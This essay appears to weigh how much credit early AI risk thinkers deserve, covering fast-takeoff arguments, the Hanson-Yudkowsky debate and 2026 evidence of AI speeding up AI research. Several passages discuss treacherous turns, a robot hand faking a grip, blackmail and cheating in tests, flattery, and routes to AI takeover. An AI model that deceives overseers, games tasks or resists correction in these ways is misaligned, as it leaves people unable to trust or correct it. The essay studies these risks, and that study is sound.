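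Kitcher and Psillos defend the view that the parts of a theory responsible for its successes are at least approximately true. Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, objects that false assumptions have also led to successful predictions. Kepler thought that the Sun was divine and pushed the planets around with rays he called a moving spirit. He reasoned that the Sun must therefore spin in the same direction as the planets, and faster than any of them orbits it. He published this in 1609, and astronomers discovered the Sun's rotation in 1611 and 1612 by watching sunspots move across its face. Kepler's prediction relied on the moving spirit, which nobody now believes in.

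Lyons finds the same in the prediction of Neptune's position in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams both overestimated the planet's mass, Le Verrier by a factor of more than two and Adams by a factor of nearly three. Both also got the shape of its orbit badly wrong, but astronomers found the planet close to where the two men had predicted.

Under Psillos's stricter version of the rule, a posit gets credit only if no suitable alternative was available. Lyons rightly answers that whether an alternative was available has no bearing on whether scientists used the posit. His examples are a serious problem for anyone who infers that a posit is true because it helped produce a success, but less of a problem for the simpler claim that any part of a theory that scientists didn't use deserves no credit for the theory's success.

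For the early AI case, the rule means that the success of the priority supports the ideas of a self-rewriting program and a fast takeoff only if the early thinkers needed those ideas to reach it. Lyons's examples show that even needing them would not be enough. The Sun spins although no spirit moves the planets, and AI could likewise deserve the attention it gets even if no fast takeoff ever comes. People who think events have vindicated the priority therefore still need separate evidence for those ideas.

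### Butler and Eliot

The idea that machines might displace humanity is much older than the model that Yudkowsky and Bostrom used to argue for it. Samuel Butler proposed it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* reports that he signed the letter "Cellarius" and reused the material in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

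Butler treated machines as a form of life that had evolved from the lever, the wedge and the pulley. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, in a passage quoted in TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*. He argued that people were giving machines the power to regulate themselves and act on their own, and that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He expected humans to end up as the machines' caretakers, and he urged people to destroy every machine immediately.

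George Eliot's version is a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), which *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints in full. Her narrator admires a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones, and he goes on to imagine machines that feed, repair and reproduce themselves. His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people to build and run them. The narrator replies that machines may need less and less attention, and that once they can reproduce, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". These machines would do everything people do without being conscious of it.

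Eliot's narrator does not claim to believe this, and when Trost asks whose premises these are, he answers that nobody really holds them. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the chapter "a very peculiar piece of writing", and it may not be a warning.

One reader of the post argued that if the core of the case for doom was available in the nineteenth century, it cannot depend much on technical facts about deep learning. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without really understanding aerodynamics, and that this does not make the Wright brothers' confidence any less technical. The first reader then said that thinking AI will probably destroy humanity takes much more evidence than thinking it might. The second largely agreed, saying that arguments a Victorian could follow might justify a probability of doom above 5 percent, but not above 50 percent.

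That seems about right, and it helps settle how much credit Butler and Eliot deserve. Butler's letter means nobody writing after 2000 can claim to have discovered the bare conclusion. But the early AI risk thinkers also explained why a machine might harm people without malice, argued that researchers could do something about it in advance, and spent years trying. Butler, like the ancient atomists, had a promising idea long before anyone could do much with it. His only advice was to destroy all machinery, which would have been a terrible policy in 1863.

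The economist John Maynard Keynes gave a more general reason for ranking them this way, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes. He thought a hypothesis proposed before the evidence arrives is often stronger, but only because its author usually had some other reason to believe it. If it was merely a guess, proposing it early adds nothing to its value.

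Butler did have a reason for concern, since machines were improving rapidly. His idea that people would come to depend on machines has not obviously done worse than Yudkowsky's mechanism of self-rewriting code. Someone who expects people to lose control gradually through such dependence is closer to Butler than to Yudkowsky. A detailed model therefore deserves more credit than a vague one only if its details help people see something true or do something useful.

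### Discovery, justification and reliability

People who disagree about the early thinkers often mean different kinds of credit. Credit for discovery goes to whoever first reaches a true result in a form that others can build on, even if their theory is unsound. Norton gives this credit to Carnot and Dalton. Credit for justification requires good reasons at the time, which Crupi claims Kepler and Galileo had. Credit for reliability requires a method that would probably produce true results again. Dalton earns none for his rule of simplest ratios, because it gave the wrong formula even for water.

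Ngo defends Yudkowsky as a discoverer and Garfinkel denies that Yudkowsky is reliable, but both can be right. Matthews goes further than Ngo when he resolves to trust the whole community much more, because that treats a past success as evidence of reliability.

A correct prediction can be evidence that the predictor has a reliable method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which someone correctly predicts 99 coin tosses. The chance of doing so by guessing is (1/2)⁹⁹, or less than one in 10²⁹, so the person almost certainly has some method, and it would be sensible to trust their prediction for the next toss. Someone who only recites the 99 results afterwards gives us no such reason to trust their next prediction. The early AI risk thinkers got one priority right, which is much closer to predicting one toss than 99, so how far to trust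 them depends on the rest of their record.

Whether they were justified depends on how strong a conclusion they drew. Nobody in 2014 could show that AI would probably destroy humanity, but Bostrom's case for the priority did not depend on showing that. Good's argument and the difficulty of specifying a goal gave his case reasonable support. This is a better defence than saying that he turned out to be right, because it would still hold if AI proved easy to control.

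Credit for discovery is harder to settle, because the result has to be true. Carnot's false theory no longer matters to physicists because Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave his principle a new basis, without caloric, around 1850. Chemists spent decades finding better evidence about atoms, and astronomers eventually gained Newton's mechanics and direct physical evidence that the Earth moves. Norton can call such cases harmless because later scientists found better support for each result.

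The early warnings about AI have been only partly confirmed. The success of deep learning has settled that AI is important, but not whether it could end humanity. The early thinkers can already claim credit for seeing how much AI would matter, but they can claim to have discovered a threat to human survival, as Carnot discovered a limit on engines, only if that threat is real.

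## Whether the priority depended on the parts that failed

A conclusion can survive losing a premise if it never needed that premise or if something else can replace it. For the early AI risk thinkers, the premise most in doubt is fast takeoff. Whether fast takeoff happens is a separate question from how much their case for prioritizing AI risk would weaken without it.

The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes two things people call "fast" progress. Progress is discontinuous if AI switches to a new mode of growth, so that a graph of its abilities shows a sudden step. But progress can also be very fast without a step. For example, if ability grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), it doubles every time the remaining time until *T* halves, and the curve is smooth all the way up. Most critics in this debate argue against the sudden step, but a smooth rise that took only a few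 weeks would leave people with much the same problem.

### What the sudden jump supported

Adamczewski (2019), who did the work at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, examined what the jump was for in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He found that the main argument of *Superintelligence* treats the alignment problem as the source of danger, assumes that one system's abilities will jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The jump supports three claims along the way:

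- One AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would have to be far more capable than every other AI in existence, but if abilities grow gradually, its closest rivals will be nearly as capable.
- People could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. After a jump, the first AI with seriously wrong goals might also be the first one too strong to correct. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will make smaller mistakes first, and engineers can learn from them.
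- The AI would probably make a "treacherous turn", which means that it would behave well until it was strong enough not to. Without a jump, people would presumably see weaker AIs try to deceive them and fail.

Without these claims, Bostrom's argument no longer shows that catastrophe is likely, but the priority doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. One reader of Adamczewski's work objected that many people whom these arguments had moved thought a jump was less than 50 percent likely, perhaps very unlikely, and still considered it worth preparing for. Another pointed out that some early worries had nothing to do with speed, such as whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its original values. Fast takeoff was therefore a working posit for the claim that catastrophe is likely, but much less clearly for the priority.

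### Later arguments that did without it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that alignment would be a problem even without a sudden jump in AI capability. In Christiano's version, as Richard Ngo describes it in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), companies build AIs that replicate human behaviour without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. These AIs soon earn most of the money and control the most important corporations. A company or country that slows down to align its AIs more closely with its values loses to competitors that don't. The AIs' decisions become too complex for people to judge, so people can no longer correct them. AIs that do not prioritize human values end up controlling most of the future's resources.

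Christiano's story depends on how far AIs are ahead of people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of the next one. His story therefore works even if thousands of AIs are about equally capable. But it may support a milder conclusion, because Adamczewski found Christiano and Grace noncommittal about whether the harm would count as an existential risk.

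The obvious objection is that people could fix the AIs' goals while the AIs were still weak. One reader answered that a visible fault may still be hard to fix, and that people would keep using an AI that was "aligned enough" to be useful. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. The second reader was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough. Both replies describe how people might fail even with more time, but neither gives much reason to think that failure is likely.

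Other writers describe risks that don't depend on misalignment either. Adamczewski lists the misuse of AI, a greater chance of war between great powers, and competition that gradually erodes what people value. None of these requires a jump, though he thinks the harm would rarely be existential. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* keeps the premise of very rapid progress but extends the concern beyond alignment to new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

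The risk of misuse does not obviously justify prioritizing AI over other powerful technologies. If misuse proves to be the main danger, the early thinkers also deserve less credit, because they chose the right technology to worry about but largely for the wrong reason.

### Why the reasons changed

Ngo wrote his post after a conference in 2019, where he noticed how much people's reasons for working on AI safety varied. He counted at least six arguments, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. This troubled him because if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe.

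He also gave a defence, which he credited to Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s, before anyone had built nuclear weapons, might have been just as divided about its reasons. Its members could have worried that someone would use the weapons deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that they would destabilize politics. The movement's overall concern would still have been sound. The comparison is limited because everyone in that movement would have agreed that the weapons were destructive, whereas people who worry about AI disagree about why it would be destructive at all.

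In a separate discussion, Ngo offered three explanations for the shift, which could all be partly true:

- The original proponents kept their views, but people who joined the field because of those arguments came to disagree with them and developed new ones.
- Some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly.
- Readers misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents had overemphasized some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis has changed.

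Ngo thought that disagreement among newcomers and changes of mind among the founders were both weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A change of emphasis is not evidence against it, because it doesn't mean anyone has found a fault in the arguments. Someone objected that even an important field would have some disagreement and changes of mind. Ngo answered that he had found more of both than he had assumed, and that this might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". That seems right, and the shift should slightly lower the confidence of anyone who had not already allowed for it.

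Another participant explained why people had stopped emphasizing recursive self-improvement. If an AI needs 500 separate abilities to take over the world, engineers could hardly build them all, so the early thinkers had to suppose that the AI would build most of them itself. If five abilities are enough, engineers can build them directly, and this became easier to believe as AI succeeded at more individual tasks. The explanation works well for self-improvement as a way to reach great ability, because deep learning supplied another way. It works less well for self-improvement as a source of speed, which the early thinkers also needed to argue that people would get no warning and no second chance.

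### Garfinkel's objections to the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel took up AI risk because he found *Superintelligence* convincing. Two years before his post about deference to Yudkowsky, he went through the book's main argument in a long interview, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

Garfinkel thought the classic arguments relied on a scenario he called the "brain in a box", in which AI has little effect on the world until, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system about as capable as a person. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued at length about what would happen after that moment, but had said much less about why it would come so abruptly. Garfinkel found it at least as plausible that AI would take over more tasks year by year. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already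 be far better than people at most of it, and many other powerful systems would exist. People would have seen smaller failures by then, and they could use some AIs to check others.

For the same reason, he doubted that a treacherous turn would take everyone by surprise. Researchers had already seen a simulated robot hand place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be gripping the object. Even if AIs got away with deception 90 percent of the time, people would catch some of them, because the chance that fifty independent attempts all succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But fifty copies of one model may all behave alike, in which case their attempts are not independent. People who catch an AI deceiving them must also work out how to train one that doesn't.

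Garfinkel's other objections were about goals. The early thinkers stressed that nobody can state human preferences precisely enough to program them. Garfinkel replied that nobody can state precisely what a face looks like either, yet engineers have trained machines to recognize faces. He also criticized the inference that AIs will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead them to. An aeroplane with 100 windows has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and closed windows, and all but one leave at least one window open, yet engineers build planes with the windows closed. This is a good answer to anyone who merely counts possible goals. It is less effective against Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence, because an AI that already has a badly chosen goal would still find money and computing power useful.

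Garfinkel thought the danger could still be real. He compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof has not established it. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident fell by roughly a factor of ten.

He still supported the growth of AI safety research. His remaining concern rested on the very general argument that AI has known safety problems, will probably become extremely powerful, and may become more dangerous as its power grows. Learning that nothing in *Superintelligence* held up would not have changed his views much. But he was no longer comfortable urging people to move into AI if they were well suited to other important work, such as preventing pandemics. He still considered AI safety a priority, but he no longer claimed that it outranked everything else by a large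 margin.

The newer arguments did not satisfy him either, because many of them existed only as a few blog posts. Robin Hanson, for example, had objected that Christiano was describing what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone hires an expert who has different interests and whose work they cannot fully check. Economists had not found that such problems get worse when the expert is smarter. Christiano replied, and the exchange mostly ended there. Hanson's point is reasonable for doctors and mechanics, but courts and rival experts keep them in check, and it is unclear what would keep AIs in check if most judges and rival experts were also AIs.

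### An illustrative calculation

A priority can remain justified after the confidence behind it is lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if takeoff is fast and 5 percent if it is slow. The total risk is then 0.5 times the probability of a fast takeoff plus 0.05 times the probability of a slow one.

| Situation | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Total risk |
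|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 70% | 50% | 5% | 36.5% |
| Fast takeoff looks less likely | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| New arguments raise the risk if takeoff is slow | 20% | 50% | 25% | 30% |

When the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 70 to 20 percent, the total risk falls by more than half, from 36.5 to 14 percent. Anyone who keeps saying 36.5 percent is overconfident, but 14 percent is easily enough to put AI among humanity's top concerns.

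The new arguments then bring the total back to 30 percent, fairly close to the original 36.5. But a fast takeoff accounts for only 10 of those 30 percentage points, compared with 35 of the 36.5 in the original view. The new arguments contribute 16 of the 30 points, so if those arguments are good, much of the credit for the present estimate belongs to people like Christiano and Grace. The early thinkers might still deserve some indirect credit for drawing them to the problem.

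The example also depends on the 5 percent. The early thinkers concentrated on fast takeoff and gave much less support to any particular risk from a slow one. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 1 percent and the risk from a slow one at 0.1 percent gets a total of only about 0.6 percent. Most of that still comes from a fast takeoff, so this person's priority depends on the premise in doubt.

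### One chain or several routes

A failed premise does the most damage to an argument that consists of a single chain of steps. If each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If one of the steps turns out to have only a 20 percent chance, the total drops to less than 7 percent. By contrast, four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 percent chance, give a total of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent, and ruling out one of them lowers the total to about 14 percent.

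The current case for the priority looks more like a set of arguments. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* opens with the argument that people will build AIs that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the AIs competent enough to control the future. This argument includes neither a sudden jump in capability nor a program that rewrites itself.

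Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the fast version of the catastrophe into six conditions and describes three ways an AI could meet them. A superintelligent AI might seize dangerous equipment that already exists behind a weak barrier, it might need only digital means, or it might have to invent new physical technology. Luuk argues that the last of these would be slow, because even a brilliant experimenter has to wait for experimental results. That is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's story about an AI that builds molecular machinery within a week, but it leaves the other two ways open. Luuk also presents the six conditions as sufficient for a fast catastrophe, so refuting one does not rule out a slow catastrophe.

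But the routes are seldom independent, so a long list of arguments can make the case look stronger than it is. Bostrom and Christiano both assume that developers will fail to solve the alignment problem, and nearly everyone in the debate assumes that AI will become far more capable. If a shared assumption is false, several routes fail at once. Four independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a total chance of about 18.5 percent, but in the extreme case where they always occur together, the total is only 5 percent.

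### Whether the core was independent of architecture

Those who credit the core of the early model say that a very capable machine with the wrong goals is dangerous however engineers build it. This is hard to deny if nobody can correct the machine, but the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Nation-states, for example, seek power without destroying every competitor.

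Justifying the priority also requires showing that people might well give the machine the wrong goals and fail to correct it, and this step does depend on the architecture. The early argument relied heavily on the difficulty of writing down a utility function that captures human values, but developers of neural networks do not write one. In the newer version that Ngo describes, a network learns from a limited number of examples and rewards, and may then apply what it has learned to new situations in ways that no human would. This version reaches the same conclusion from a premise about machine learning. Yudkowsky's old example of the network and the smiling faces anticipated that premise, so the early thinkers deserve part of the credit for repairing the argument.

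People's ability to correct the machine's goals depends on how fast AI advances and how much strong AIs resemble weak ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity will get only one try. Harms defends this in *Contra Collier on IABIED* by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect. Everything they already know about spacecraft would be relevant, but everyone would die if they missed.

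The comparison is fair, but Christiano has drawn a distinction that limits what follows from it. According to a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. The philosopher Will MacAskill, also quoted there, expects people to align an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. *Continuity Assumptions* adds that developers could keep testing a model for deception throughout its training, and would probably notice the problem before it became unmanageable.

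Harms concedes that nobody knows how similar the first dangerous AI will be to its predecessors. An AI too weak to take over might never scheme, since scheming would gain it nothing, and then tests on weak AIs would miss the problem. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier wrote that she would accept the claim that there is "an unacceptably high chance" that everyone dies. She rejected only the claim that everyone certainly will, which she thinks does require a radical break. Her position is the most convincing one here, because without such a break the core of the model supports the priority but not Yudkowsky's near certainty.

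### The price of generality

An argument that would hold for any kind of AI makes few predictions about a particular kind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). They have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They call a theory about deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about AIs that come before superintelligence, though they do not ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They compare suspecting friendly AIs of hiding terrible goals to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

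Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence of "alien drives" in existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human drives better. S.K. responds in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that one model's obsession with spirals is hard to explain in human terms. Because both sides can so easily fit the same behaviour to their theories, "alien" is too vague to be a useful prediction.

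Defenders have better replies than this. A commenter on a repost of the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can justify worry before anyone observes such behaviour. S.K. adds that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. Other defenders say their side did make risky predictions, because many people had denied that general AI would arrive in their lifetimes or had expected it to be a passive tool. On this view, the theory is untestable only against rivals who also expected capable AI agents but thought the agents would be safe, and those rivals' theory is just as untestable.

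The point about logical arguments is correct, but a valid argument is only as certain as its premises. If the theory of hidden bad goals and the theory of good goals both predict friendly behaviour from weak AIs, friendly behaviour neither refutes nor supports the pessimists. Collier's point about probability also applies here. If the pessimists treat blackmail in a test as evidence for their theory, they cannot treat its absence as no evidence at all.

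Barnett and colleagues also rely on a prediction about systems nobody had built. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found problems and patched them, and they are confident that this will continue. But none of those models was strong enough to resist the patches. Both sides can test their predictions at the stage in between, where an AI can resist correction in some situations but is still too weak to win. If Barnett and colleagues are right, people will notice the AI's failures at that stage and fix them in a way that still works on its successors.

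## Self-improvement, computing power and takeoff: predictions against events

Nobody can fully test the early arguments about control before someone builds a superhuman AI. The early AI risk thinkers' account of how AI would grow is easier to check, because AI has been growing. It combines four claims:

- AI improves AI, and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement.
- The gains stay inside one project, which leaves everyone else behind.
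- The process needs little hardware.
- It leads to a fast takeoff, lasting weeks at most.

Any of these could be true without the others. By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, although people still directed the work. The evidence weighed against the claims about a single project and little hardware. Nobody had seen a rise within weeks, though it could not be ruled out.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

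Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these claims from 2008 to 2013, first on a blog, then in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and later in further writing. Yudkowsky called a fast takeoff by a single AI "FOOM". Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, because no single project could do all the work. Both men thought such machines would probably arrive this century, and neither claimed to know the decade.

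Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement depended partly on more ordinary questions, such as whether AI systems can share what they learn. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) searches the text of their debate for predictions that the following fifteen years tested. Using one long document reduced the risk of cherry-picking, which had weakened Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures.

For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. For example, if someone who believed Hanson would have given an event a 60 percent chance and someone who believed Yudkowsky would have given it 20 percent, the event favours Hanson by three to one. Neither man gave such numbers, so 1a3orn had to judge the size of each surprise.

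| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Cyc project a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
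| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Cyc is a huge database of facts that people have entered by hand, with software that reasons from them. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all its English words with random strings and seeing what it could still do. He thought it would represent a few simple mathematical objects and nothing about the real world. He was right about its prospects, since today's language models work without it. He also came out ahead on brain emulation, but that counts for less because both men were very unsure about dates.

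Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how easily AIs could share knowledge and improvements. Yudkowsky was struck by how much AI designs differed in 2008. He thought even two AIs of the same design would store what they had separately learned about apples in what amounted to different languages. Hanson argued from the history of technology that inventions start out in many styles and then converge. Most developers have since settled on the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text. Engineers can even combine two differently trained versions of an image model by averaging their weights.

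The least accurate prediction was about hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He added that a superintelligent designer could do it with much less. Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". That describes AlexNet well, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. Its makers wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week.

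Yudkowsky wrote that he could not rule out a large agency developing AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, which is close to what happened. But he clearly thought this less likely, and he dismissed forecasters who reasoned from the computing power of the brain.

1a3orn found other predictions harder to score. Yudkowsky thought that roughly ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, while Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn thought recent progress looked more like Hanson's picture, and cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But if "few insights" meant that one simple design would work across many fields, Yudkowsky did better. He later said he had argued for something like this in the debate, using the example that people can design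 cars without a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the text for that example but could not find it.

They also disagreed about how much an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his view. Language models, however, learn from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn did not judge either man to be right on this question. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming has since given Yudkowsky's view a little more support, though the models are still trained on human text first.

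1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. A later reviewer wrote that if people still seriously disagree about whether a prediction came true, it may have been astrology all along. That criticism is fair for the predictions about insights and human knowledge, but not for the ones about Cyc and hardware.

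These were all side predictions. In 2023, AI did too little AI research for anyone to say much about whether it would speed that research up.

### AI that improves AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Faster coding can also speed up research only to a limited extent. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher goes only twice as fast.

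The company's tests of research skill are more informative. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the best model managed about a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents shared findings as they worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

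People had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Claude was weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model suggested a better next step in 64 percent of them. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor without people.

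None of this shows how much faster AI is improving as a result, and staff surveys are a poor guide. In March 2026 the median respondent among 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected that an earlier Anthropic survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to be much use in assessing risk. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

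METR then spent eleven weeks investigating at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. It measured progress on an index that puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never run on the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

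METR guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80 percent of the increase. Taken literally, this guess implies that without AI the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level, since a fifth of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

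This is the best evidence so far that the loop exists, but it has weaknesses. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Most of the tasks have clear answers, which makes them easier for AI than much real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent largely on trust.

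A faster rise in benchmark scores need not come from AI doing research, either. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration of about 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within that faster period, and the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

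It also surprised people who took self-improvement seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's unreleased models made it hard to argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, although someone who looked only at public models could still have done so.

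Anthropic has its own threshold for this, which Cotra describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI plausibly explains the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress,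 not on what it had observed in current models.

So a self-improvement loop exists, but people are still part of it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls a working group that could not agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it "already seems true today" if AI only has to do some of the steps and greatly speed up the whole process. The current loop is closer to Good's machine that designs a better machine than to Yudkowsky's program that rewrites the code of its own thinking. Claude writes training code and runs experiments, which lead to a different model some months later.

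The early thinkers deserve credit for expecting such a loop when many experts dismissed it. The loop is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, because Hanson also expected AIs to help improve AI. It would even be easier to start if, as Hanson thought, research is mostly thousands of small improvements, since an AI could contribute by working through them. An AI that had to supply rare flashes of genius might never start. *When AI builds itself* makes much the same argument, noting that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart.

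To know whether the self-improvement loop has closed, outsiders would need to see a company's AI choose the research directions, run the experiments and train a better successor while people only watched. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes. These measures are sensible, particularly if outside evaluators check the numbers.

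### One project or many

Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay where they were made because AI designs would be incompatible. He thought an AI could more easily improve its own code than sell the improvement to another AI with different code. This was wrong. Anthropic says it made redactions in the METR report because the information could accelerate other AI developers. It would have no such reason for secrecy if its methods were useless to anyone else.

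No small team has moved far ahead of everyone else, either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both pursuing self-improving AI, and Conitzer lists several startups that are also trying, including Recursive. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, it found progress at 1.4 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its true acceleration less than 1.9 times. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the index understates how good Anthropic's models are.

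But secrecy can confine gains even when the designs are compatible. Companies use their best models internally before release, with far more computing power than any customer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic could not see its competitors' training data, so this is an interested party's guess.

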